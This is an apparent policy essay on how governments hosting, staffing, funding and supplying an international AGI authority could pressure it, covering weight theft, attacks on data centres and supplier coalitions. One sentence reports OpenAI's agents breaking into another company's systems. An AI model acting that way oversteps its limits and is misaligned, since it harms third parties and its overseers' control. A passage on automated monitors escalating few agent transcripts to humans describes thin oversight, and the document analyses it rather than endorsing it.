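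The main quarrels were over the veto, inspection and who would disarm first, so the failure is little evidence against spreading the plants. The commission kept the idea in its second report, in September 1947, and wanted the treaty to set the distribution because it thought the question too important for world security to leave to the authority. However, the Soviet Union objected to foreign-run plants on its own soil, and China could raise the same objection if an American-led AI authority asked it to host some of its sites.

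### What a host would gain from a data centre

The chips and the model weights are the two things worth seizing in a data centre. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a finger-sized drive, and a 100-gigabit-per-second line could send it abroad in 80 seconds.

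| What the host takes | What it could do | How soon | Would the others notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | Train and run its own models | Weeks to months | Yes, at once |
| A copy of the weights only | Run the authority's model on other chips | Days, if it has enough chips | Possibly never |
| Both | Run the authority's model on a large scale, including for AI research | Hours to days | Yes, but too late to prevent it |

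Chips fit the 1946 comparison fairly well. If the host state seized them, the authority would know at once, and the host would need time and skilled people to do anything important with them. Chipmakers could also refuse to supply the host with more, so its share of the world's compute would soon shrink, as in the earlier embargo calculation.

The nuclear planners' approach suits model weights badly. A host government can copy weights and leave the original in place, so the theft might not give the danger signal those planners relied on. The other members also wouldn't have a year to respond, because the model would already be finished. If they demanded the weights back, the host could return one copy and keep another. Inspectors can't check that a government has deleted every copy of a file the way they can check that it has left a plant.

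The consultants had separated the American nuclear monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. They accepted that the knowledge would eventually spread, partly because a country that had all the theory would still need many years to build the plants. Model weights can spread as easily as knowledge, but a government that already has a large stock of chips can run the weights straight away.

Spreading sites among many countries could make the authority less dependent on any one host, but each site that served the newest model would need a complete copy of the weights, which the host government could take. The authority could store complete copies at only a few sites, or divide the weights among members as MacAskill suggests, but it would have to bring the divided weights together somewhere to run the model.

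The location of the chips would still matter after a model's weights were stolen, because a government with eight times as many chips as another could run eight times as many copies of the same model. For AI, the 1946 test would then be whether a host that seized the chips on its territory, and perhaps the weights with them, would have a large advantage in computing power over other governments.

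### Half the sites in one country

Forethought's siting rule passes this test for the smaller founders but not for the United States. In a 5-gigawatt fleet, the United States would host 2.5 gigawatts, the equivalent of about 1.75 million H100s. If the other eight founders split their half equally, each would host about 0.31 gigawatts, or about 220,000 H100s. At the speed estimated earlier, the United States could train a model at the 10²⁷ FLOP limit on seized machines in two to three weeks, while a smaller founder would need three to six months.

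If Japan seized the sites on its territory, the other founders would still have 94% of the fleet. If the United States seized those on its own, it would have 50%, and the other eight governments, on four continents, could match it only by pooling all their machines. If one of them stayed out, the remaining seven would have 44% of the original fleet. They would also need American permission to buy most new chips, while the United States could keep buying.

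The actual imbalance would probably be larger, because the calculation leaves out chips that American companies own outside the project. In an emergency, the US government could combine the ones on American soil with the project's sites.

A distribution in the spirit of 1946 would give the United States about 20% of the compute and each of the other eight founders 10%, so that any two of them could match it. The United States would be unlikely to accept this, since it could otherwise build AGI by itself. An American project without partners would leave the others with no share, so half is a real improvement for them, even though it fails the nuclear planners' test.

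MacAskill relies on kill switches and divided weights to prevent an American takeover. His draft treaty is interim, with a definitive one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The consultants also accepted a period of American advantage, but they expected it to end as the authority built plants elsewhere. Under the Intelsat for AGI plan, that advantage could last through the years when the United States would be most tempted to seize the sites.

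### Attacks from outside

A headquarters agreement binds only the host, and other states can attack a site from abroad. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) counts all three as struck. Amazon's statement, which appears in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), supports RUSI's account that only the two Emirati sites took direct hits.

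The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply. Technology Magazine's *How Conflict Is Threatening the Gulf’s Cloud Infrastructure* also describes fires and water damage, and Kahn reports outages in banking and payments. Amazon divides its UAE region into three "availability zones", groups of data centres that are separate enough for the others to keep working if one fails. Two of the three went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company.

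Separating sites protects against accidents such as fires and equipment faults, which rarely happen in two places at once. But an attacker could hit several sites at the same time, so an authority would need enough spare capacity to keep operating after losing them.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked the sites because of their role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". An AI authority could easily face the same accusation. If its members' armed forces used its models, an enemy of any one member might treat all the authority's data centres as military targets, including those in countries that had stayed out of the war. A site in the Gulf would also expose the authority to the host's disputes with its neighbours.

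The attacks are good evidence that cheap drones can put large data centres out of action. They are much weaker evidence that a government would bomb one to stop AI development, because the targets were commercial cloud sites and the war had other causes. However, MacAskill lists strikes on data centres among the threats that other countries might make if the United States tried to build AGI alone.

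The same exposure to attack would make a seized site less valuable to the host, which would have to defend the buildings for as long as it wanted to use them. The consultants of 1946 expected other nations to use the time after a seizure for countermeasures, and a missile strike would be a quick one. But the threat of a strike would be credible only against a fairly weak host. The Netherlands or Japan would be very unlikely to bomb a data centre in Texas, especially while relying on the United States for defence.

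## Staff and money

A host country that seized a data centre would still need people who knew how to run it. The AI authority would need such people too, and their home governments would have some influence over them. In its first years, the authority would also need money from member governments, because it could not sell access to models it had not yet trained.

### How governments keep a hold on staff

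The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, but also calls for recruitment from as many countries as possible. The UN therefore calculates a "desirable range" of posts for each member, which works as a loose national quota. A member's budget contribution counts for 55% of the calculation, membership itself for 40% and population for 5%.

Secondment gives a government more control over an official, who works for the organisation but keeps a job at home that the government chooses. The Soviet Union staffed its UN posts this way. In 1983 one of its secondees, Vladimir Yakimetz, resigned from Soviet service and asked for asylum in the United States. The UN let his contract lapse that December, and its staff tribunal and the International Court of Justice both left the decision standing. Recall is less reliable because the official can refuse. In 1978 Moscow recalled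 Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official at the UN, who had been spying for the United States, but he refused to go.

Governments can also decide who passes a security check. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked at the UN or applied to work there. An AI authority that guarded its models properly would have to ask governments to vet its staff, so each government could quietly block its own citizens. A Canadian researcher might get access to model weights more easily than a Dutch or Korean one, because Canada belongs to the Five Eyes.

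MacAskill's note for Forethought includes the blunter threat of banning citizens from working for AI projects based in the United States. The United States did something similar to China in October 2022, when it required Americans, wherever they lived, to get a licence before helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop servicing customers in China. A Dutch or Canadian government would probably need a new law to do the same, and some of its best researchers might change citizenship instead. Sanctions on individuals, like those on International Criminal Court judges, can also apply to people who are not citizens.

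Novosad and Werker (2019), in *Who Runs the International System?*, studied the nationality of the UN's most senior officials over 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries held far more of these posts than expected for their size. Countries with more economic and military power, and those that invested more in diplomacy, also tended to hold more posts. Governments evidently think the posts are worth competing for. But the study measures who gets them, so it is only indirect evidence that officials favour their home countries.

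### What a recall would do to an AI authority

The contractor under MacAskill's plan might be Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most of the researchers would then work for an American employer, and the United States would have more power over them than any other member would.

The smaller founders would still have talent to withhold. MacAskill gives access to foreign talent as one reason for Washington to accept partners, since researchers from other countries might become nervous about helping to build AGI that the United States alone would control. He adds that an international project might more easily recruit the best Americans, who might be reluctant to work for their own government and accept strict security.

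If the authority had 2,000 researchers and lost all 100 who were Dutch, the other 1,900 could carry on, though a team that lost most of its members might need a year to recover. The Dutch researchers would also take home what they remembered. The authority can encrypt model weights, but it can't stop a government from asking its own citizens how the project trains its models. Recalling researchers would therefore be most useful to a group of states planning to start a rival project, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI".

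### Staff as a check on the leadership

An engineer can refuse an order, tell outsiders about it or resign. This protects even states with no citizens on the staff. MacAskill's draft treaty gives AI loyal to a single country as an example of what the members should rule out. If the director or the largest member wanted to build such a model anyway, many engineers would have to help or keep quiet.

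In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire, but the Pentagon gave the work to other companies. Staff can also protect a leader from those meant to supervise him. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. He returned within five days, and most of the board members who had removed him lost their seats.

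A more recent case is harder to interpret. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies in a post of "gambling with our lives", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Altman called for slower development. Coxon's post added to the public alarm, but the executives may have reacted mainly to OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems that summer.

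An AI authority's staff would have less freedom than Coxon. Anyone with a security clearance can go to prison for leaking, and strict secrecy limits how much each employee knows about the whole project.

### How much of the research AI already does

The authority would depend less on researchers if AI could do their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, uses a scale of AI involvement devised by Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (no human). At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

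Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It did more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above, where the AI does large pieces under close human direction. It did none of the measured work at level 5.

These ratings come from Anthropic's own models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. The company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude judged the level of automation. The rise since February is probably real because it is so large, but 26% is not a precise figure. OpenAI's agents also still need human help. The company said in September 2026 that over half of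 their successful tasks of four to eight hours required it.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has made the best outside check. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

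Most of the help Anthropic gets from AI in its own development comes through people using it as an assistant, and human researchers remain in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

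A twelvefold gain for individuals can fit with a twofold gain for the company. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*).

If AI does its share of the work 12 times as fast as people (*k* = 12), the whole job goes twice as fast when that share (*a*) is about 55%. People would still do the other 45% at the old speed, and a walkout would stop that part at once. This is a rough illustration, because the polls may exaggerate and progress depends on compute as well as labour. But The Decoder reports such a bottleneck at Anthropic, where AI writes code faster than people can review it.

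Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarises METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own but that development could accelerate further.

### How soon an authority could do without researchers

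Some forecasters expect the remaining human share of AI research to disappear quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic warned in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

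Todd's extrapolation could be wrong by several years, because it rests on a few months of data from one company and the tasks that remain may be the hardest, such as deciding which experiments are worth a billion dollars of compute. Even so, if governments agreed on an authority in 2028, it would need at least two years to build its first data centres, and by then it might need far fewer researchers than AI companies employ now.

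A smaller staff could strengthen or weaken states' leverage over an authority. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If an authority had only 100 researchers, each one who left would matter more. But it could also choose all 100 from one country, or for their loyalty to the director, leaving other states with no one they could recall.

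The staff may become less able to check the leadership while the authority still needs them, because engineers can't refuse to take part in work that only AI agents and their monitors have seen. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August. Automated monitors flagged around 100,000 transcripts of their work each week, and about 50 of those reached a person. People were still directing the research, but they saw very little of what the agents did.

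### Technicians and guards

Data-centre technicians do physical work, so AI that writes code replaces little of it, and robots are much less capable than that AI. A one-gigawatt site with 700,000 H100s that lost 10% of its chips a year would have about 190 failures a day. If each repair took an hour, 24 people working eight-hour shifts could keep up. With electricians, cooling engineers and guards, the whole site might need a few hundred people.

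Most of the technicians would live nearby, under the host's laws. If the host ordered them to stay at home, the site could keep computing for a while, since it would lose less than 1% of its chips in a month. But a failed pump or transformer could shut down a whole hall, and nobody would be there to fix it. The authority could fly in technicians from other members only if the host gave them visas. Being able to keep technicians at home would give the host little extra leverage, because it could already cut the power, but the technicians would have some bargaining power if they went on strike.

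Guards could not keep out the host's army, but they would control who entered the building each day. A director who wanted to defy the member states and lock out their inspectors would need the guards' help. The guards would therefore remain a small check on the leadership even after research was automated.

### How members use unpaid contributions

Governments fund international organisations mainly through assessed contributions, which are compulsory membership fees, and voluntary contributions, which donors often earmark for a particular purpose. Erin Graham argued in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that earmarking shifts control from the members as a group to individual donors. A member of an AI authority could pay extra for safety research, or for military uses that the other members would not have included in the common budget.

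The UN does little to punish members that pay late. Under Article 19 of its Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. When the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping in the 1960s, the Assembly avoided formal votes for almost its whole 1964 session so that it would not have to apply the rule to them.

Member states have sometimes won concessions by withholding their dues. By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN over a billion dollars, and in 1999 Congress agreed to pay $926 million of it if the UN met certain conditions. One was a cut in the American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%, which the General Assembly accepted in December 2000. The pressure took years to work, and the cut meant other members had to pay more.

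The UN's cash shortage of 2025–2026 shows how quickly unpaid dues can disrupt an international organization. A UN official told the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ that unpaid contributions were at a record when 2026 began (*В ООН оценили задолженность стран-членов в бюджет на начало 2026 года*, 2026). In July the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned, "We don't have cash beyond August", according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). The United States and China are together assessed 42% of the regular budget, and neither had paid in full. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports the payments that relieved the shortage.

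| Date in 2026 | The UN's regular budget |
|---|---|
| January | $1.5 billion in unpaid contributions |
| Early July | 119 of 193 members have paid; cash left until the end of August |
| September | The United States pays $725 million and China $641 million |
| October | $1.46 billion still unpaid, over 90% of it owed by one member |

The two September payments together would cover nearly five months of a $3.45 billion annual budget. Members owed another $4.1 billion for peacekeeping, which has a separate budget.

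The UN's own rules made the shortage worse. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports that, until the Assembly changed the rule on 30 June, the UN had to return unspent money to members even when they had never paid it in. The Hitavada reports that the budget fell 7% from the previous year, while an official quoted by ПРАЙМ spoke of a cut of about 15%, with some 2,600 jobs cut or left vacant. The figures may measure different things, since the first compares approved budgets and the second describes an emergency plan.

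According to The Hitavada, the American government was withholding money from the UN partly for ideological reasons. It still paid a large part of what it owed, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly arrears harm an organization than of what concessions a state can win by withholding money. The UN also had almost no other income, whereas an AI authority could become rich.

### What members could withhold from an AI authority

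If the founders paid for MacAskill's trillion-dollar training run in proportion to their equity, the United States would owe $520 billion and the other eight would owe about $19 billion each on average. Based on revenue estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 5-gigawatt fleet serving paying customers would earn about $10 billion a month. Before costs, the authority could replace a smaller founder's payment in two months, but replacing the American payment would take more than four years.

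The smaller members would therefore have the most financial leverage before the authority had customers, and they would keep it for longer if they paid their share in yearly instalments rather than all at the start. If a government stopped paying, the authority could also sell more equity. MacAskill's staged sales are partly meant to finance successive training runs, and investors might gladly make up the shortfall.

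His draft treaty also lets members contribute services or products instead of money. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, gets most of its contributions this way, as parts that each member builds. In the 2008 budget, the US Congress gave ITER about $11 million of the $160 million that the government had requested. The other members carried on, and the United States later resumed its payments. But if a member doesn't deliver a magnet it was assigned to build, the project can't make up for it by borrowing money. South Korea would have more leverage if it paid its share in high-bandwidth memory than in cash, though this would be leverage over chips rather than funding.

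### How long these holds would last

A government that withdrew researchers or money would usually need months to force the authority to concede, far longer than if it cut the power and perhaps a little less than with a chip embargo. Among losses of staff or money, only the loss of technicians could stop a site within days, and only the host state could easily cause it.

Members' leverage through research staff could be mostly gone by the early 2030s, or sooner if the faster forecasts are right. Smaller members' financial leverage might end at about the same time, once the authority earned more than they contributed. The United States could keep its financial leverage for as long as each new training run cost several years' revenue. Threats to cut off chips and electricity would probably remain useful for much longer than control over staff, because replacement fabs and power stations would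 still have to be built, however much research AI agents did.

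## What the authority can threaten in return, and whether suppliers hold together

A government that stops supplying an AI authority risks retaliation. In its first years, the authority would have little to retaliate with, because it would still be buying chips and training models. Once many people used its models, it could withhold access to the models, the research they produced, time on its chips, or a member's share of the profits.

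### What the authority could withhold

Of the possible threats, cutting off access to the models would hurt soonest. The authority could close a country's accounts in minutes, and banks, hospitals and software companies there would notice the same day. The US government did something similar in June 2026, when it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, over cybersecurity worries. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that American allies lost the model as a side effect of a domestic decision, and he told 80,000 Hours that American users lost it too. The episode shows how fast a government can cut off a model, but Washington wasn't trying to win a concession from anyone.

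A country that lost access could turn to another provider or to a freely downloadable model, which might be about four months behind. Leicht expects that gap to grow as companies keep their best models to themselves, and Anthropic already restricts using Fable to build rival frontier models. MacAskill's limit on training runs outside the project would also widen the gap. The limit is meant to prevent a race, but it would leave supplier states without a good alternative to the authority.

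An authority that held most of the world's compute could refuse to lend it to a country's companies and universities. The United States nearly began rationing chips by country in 2025, under a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration revoked. The rule would have limited sales to most EU members, as Negele and colleagues note, but exempted the rest, including the Netherlands and Germany. If the EU had wanted to retaliate by withholding lithography machines, the Netherlands, which makes them, and Germany, which makes their mirrors, would have had the least reason to join in.

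Research results are harder to keep from one country, because they spread through patents, publications and products. Leicht thinks a lead of a few months matters little as long as a new product takes two years to reach the market, but would matter more once factories could put AI designs into production quickly.

The authority could easily withhold profits, since doing so would save it money. But if a 5-gigawatt fleet earned $10 billion a month, a smaller founder's share would be less than $190 million a month, even if the fleet had no costs. A government worried about the control of advanced AI would be unlikely to give way over about $2 billion a year.

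### Applying the test to both sides

In the earlier invented example, a supplier country would lose $35 billion by stopping chip deliveries and valued its demand at $40 billion, so its threat was credible. Suppose the authority responds by cutting off the country's AI services, which costs the country's economy $2 billion a month. If the country needs a year to find a comparable provider, it loses another $24 billion, for a total of $59 billion, and it should drop the threat. If it can switch within a month, the total is only $37 billion and the threat is still credible.

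The authority's threat in return must also be credible. If the authority earns $100 million a month from that country, a year without those fees would cost it $1.2 billion. That is far less than the $50 billion it would lose by delaying its model, so it should be willing to carry out the threat.

A large group of customers would be harder to punish. Negele and colleagues put the EU at about 17% of the world economy. If the EU bought the same share of the authority's services, cutting it off would cost the authority about $20 billion a year. In this example the authority would still accept that loss rather than the delay, but the decision would be harder.

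An American government that refused to supply the authority would have much less to fear from it than a Dutch one. The authority's director would need the support of the other members to suspend one of them, and under MacAskill's voting rules the United States could take most decisions alone. Unless the treaty listed suspension as a major decision, the United States could suspend the Netherlands by itself. The other eight founders could never outvote the United States to suspend it.

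### China's rare earths and the American response

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. China has about 70% of the world's capacity to refine them, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). China also controls the supply of gallium, a metal used in chips that handle electric power, with a 99% share in 2024 according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

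| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | China restricts exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, after Washington tightens its chip controls |
| April 2025 | After President Trump announces new tariffs, China requires export licences for seven rare earths |
| 9 October 2025 | China extends its controls to goods made abroad that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths |
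| October 2025 | Trump threatens a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software |
| November 2025 | Following a meeting between Trump and President Xi in Busan, South Korea, both sides suspend several of their measures for a year |
| November 2026 | China extends its suspensions by two months, into January 2027 |

The October rule resembled the American rules that apply to foreign-made chips. A company outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value.

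Both governments got something from the deal. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that Washington agreed to delay a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reports that the United States also shelved the 100% tariff and cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%. China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

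Both sides kept some of their older restrictions. China still requires licences for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025. Trump said Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips would still not go to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

China's threat met the first part of the test, because nobody expected Western refineries to make up the shortfall within a year. The American threats were serious too, but Washington threatened so many measures that we can't tell which one moved Beijing. The deal also settled little. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026) that China has suspended restrictions on the United States without giving up its system of controls. A day after the latest extension of that suspension, Washington announced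 plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China.

The licences may be more useful to Beijing than a ban, because officials can slow deliveries by taking longer over the paperwork, without announcing a refusal. A supplier of the AI authority could do the same, and the authority might not know for weeks whether the delay was a threat or a backlog.

If China restricted metals that the authority's chipmakers needed, the authority could respond only weakly. China has its own AI companies, so losing the authority's models would harm it far less than it would harm the Netherlands.

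### Nexperia, where both sides found substitutes

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips for cars and other products. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, cut, packaged and tested the chips for about 70% of Nexperia's shipments.

In autumn 2025 the Dutch government intervened to stop Nexperia from moving operations to China. A court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. On 4 October China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips, and carmakers soon ran short. China eased the ban in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order after talks, although the court's measures stayed in force. In *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*, Jacobs describes this settlement as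 very incomplete.

Nexperia's Chinese unit and its European headquarters kept fighting. According to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026), the Chinese unit declared itself independent, and the headquarters stopped sending it wafers, saying the unit had not paid. By March 2026 the Chinese unit said it was making its own chips from wafers obtained elsewhere. Meanwhile, Nexperia's European managers planned a $300 million expansion in Malaysia and wanted 90% of production to come from outside China by mid-2026.

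Each side benefits from saying it no longer needs the other, so both may be exaggerating their success. The costs are easier to see. IO+'s *Nexperia parent company risks (reputational) damage* (2026) reports job losses at Nexperia and an auditor's refusal to approve Wingtech's accounts. By mid-November 2026, Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70% that year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). In May Wingtech sued Nexperia in a Chinese court for 8 billion yuan (about €1 billion), and in November Nexperia announced a $2 billion claim against Wingtech in Amsterdam. Wingtech rejects the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

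In the Nexperia dispute, the two governments took about a month to back down, but by then the companies had started replacing each other. Likewise, a supplier that threatened an AI authority might give it a good reason to start paying for a substitute, even if deliveries resumed within weeks. Nexperia's Chinese unit needed only months to find new wafers because many companies can make simple transistors, whereas TSMC's most advanced chips currently have no alternative supplier.

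### The space station, where neither side could leave

The American and Russian sections of the International Space Station depend on each other. NASA explains that Russia provides the thrust that raises the station's orbit and moves it away from debris. American gyroscopes keep it pointed in the right direction day to day, and American solar panels supply some of the Russian section's electricity. The space historian John Logsdon told AFP, in a report carried by The Moscow Times (2022), that making the station interdependent was "a very conscious decision" when Russia joined in 1994. The planners also wanted to save money and time.

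The International Space Station partnership survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, NASA looked for ways to keep the station in orbit without Russia, although its head of space operations, Kathy Lueders, said operating alone would be very difficult. That spring Dmitry Rogozin, who ran the Russian space agency, said his government had already decided to leave and would give a year's notice.

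Analysts quoted by KACU (2022) were unsure how seriously to take him, partly because he had made similar threats before. Russia also had a lot to lose, since most of its human spaceflight work was supplying and operating the station. Quartz noted that Russian spacecraft could not reach China's station from their existing launch sites. That summer the Russian flight director, Vladimir Solovyov, said Russia needed to stay until it had its own station. In July 2026 Russia agreed to take part until 2030.

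By the earlier test, carrying out Rogozin's threat would have hurt NASA, but the threat wasn't credible. Russia did not get Western sanctions lifted, and the United States did not get Russia out of Ukraine by threatening to switch off the station's power. Their dependence on each other kept the station running but gave neither much influence over anything else.

This kind of mutual dependence might make an AI authority as hard to break up as the station, but its members might be far more tempted to leave. A member that left with chips and model weights could start a rival project, whereas the station has little commercial or military value, and neither partner could have used its half to get ahead of the other.

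The station also offers an example of dependence that ran mostly one way. After the space shuttle retired in 2011, the United States had no spacecraft that could carry astronauts, so NASA paid Russia for seats. Russia lost the power to charge for them only nine years later, when SpaceX's Crew Dragon began flying crews in 2020. According to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026), the two countries now exchange seats without payment.

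### Three suppliers that can each block, and three that must agree

If several suppliers wanted the same concession from the authority, their chance of getting it would depend on whether the authority could replace one supplier with another. Suppose three states each value the concession at $10 billion, any state that refuses to supply the authority loses $4 billion, and the authority concedes if it can't get the supply.

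If the three states are interchangeable suppliers, any one of them can fill the whole order, so all three must refuse. Each would then gain $6 billion. But if one state kept selling while the others refused, it would take over the $4 billion of business that each of them had given up. It would gain $8 billion without any concession, so it would choose to sell, and the other two would lose $4 billion each. The coalition would hold only if each state valued the concession at more than $12 billion, and even then each would have to trust the other two.

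If each of the three states makes a different part that the authority can't do without, one refusal is enough. The state that refuses gains $6 billion, while the other two gain $10 billion each and pay nothing. Each state therefore hopes that another will refuse, a situation game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. In one stable outcome, each state refuses with a probability of about 37%. The chance that at least one of the other two refuses is then 1 − 0.63², or 60%, so a state that doesn't refuse gains $6 billion on average, the same as one that does. The authority faces at least one refusal about 75% of the time.

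| | Three interchangeable suppliers | Three indispensable suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals needed | All three | Any one |
| Temptation | Sell what the others withhold | Let another state pay for the refusal |
| Chance of a successful refusal if each independently refuses 30% of the time | 3% | 66% |
| What the authority must do to keep its supply | Win over one state | Satisfy all three |

Indispensable suppliers can also solve their problem more cheaply by compensating the one that refuses. If the other two states each paid it $1.3 billion, each of the three would gain about $8.7 billion. The EU might arrange something like this for the Netherlands and Germany, although its members still control their own exports.

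Most of the chip supply chain looks like the second case, since no step can replace another. Money, researchers and, with enough spare capacity, electricity are closer to the first, since another member can usually provide them. Memory is in between. The American firm Micron could replace some of what South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung withheld, but in a shortage it would have few spare chips to sell. Suppliers that look replaceable over five years may therefore be impossible to replace within six months.

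Having several indispensable suppliers also has drawbacks for the members. Any one of them could stop the authority for a selfish reason as easily as for a good one. Each would also have reason to ask for a lot without considering the others' demands, so their combined demands could exceed what the authority was willing to grant.

Leicht's plan for a group of middle powers to build a frontier model shows both problems. The group would need American chips, so he proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales, the group would withhold lithography machines, materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory. He thinks this is more promising than the usual talk of using ASML as a weapon, because several countries would act together and the threat would also target Nvidia, which could lobby the American government to let sales continue. He also considers the group's request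 modest, since it would only be asking for permission to buy chips.

He still calls it "a highly risky bet", because the group would use up its main bargaining power to protect one project. He also doubts that South Korea, Japan or the United Kingdom would reliably join. The United States could offer any member data-centre investment or an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He proposes making members put in most of their money and other resources at the start, with no way to take them back. This would discourage members from leaving, but the shield depends on their withholding exports, and a government that had already contributed could still refuse to do that.

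### When the whole supply chain is inside

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen if AI improved so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively became a world government. Other countries could try to prevent this by threatening war or by withholding chipmaking components until the leading country shared its model weights. The note argues that such threats would be less likely to succeed against a group of governments, partly because the group could include the whole semiconductor supply chain. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and its conclusions as weakly held.

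This seems right about outsiders, who can't withhold what they don't have. But ASML would still be under Dutch law if the Netherlands joined, and SK Hynix would still be under South Korean law if South Korea did. Any remaining power to cut off the authority's chips would belong to a few of its own members. With MacAskill's founding group, Taiwan would also have some of that power, because it would be outside the group.

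| State | Could it stop the authority's supply of advanced chips? | Place in MacAskill's plan |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, through its chip designers and export law | Founder with 52% of the votes |
| Taiwan | Yes, through TSMC | Could apply to join later |
| Netherlands | Yes, but slowly, through ASML | Founder with about 2% |
| Germany | Yes, but slowly, through Zeiss | Founder with about 2% |
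| South Korea | Largely, through memory | Founder with about 2% |
| Japan | Possibly, through wafers and films | Founder with about 2% |
| United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | No | Founders with about 2% each |
| China | Not alone, but it could make some metals scarce | Invited, but not as a founder |

The 2% figures are averages. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would have votes, sites and researchers, but nothing the chip industry couldn't get elsewhere. They would need the support of the supply-chain states to make a serious threat.

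If the treaty required two thirds of the founders to approve major decisions, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan could block one by voting together, and might not need to threaten anyone. Insisting on that rule before they joined would probably serve them better than threatening to stop deliveries later, when the authority would have a stock of chips and could withhold AI services from them.

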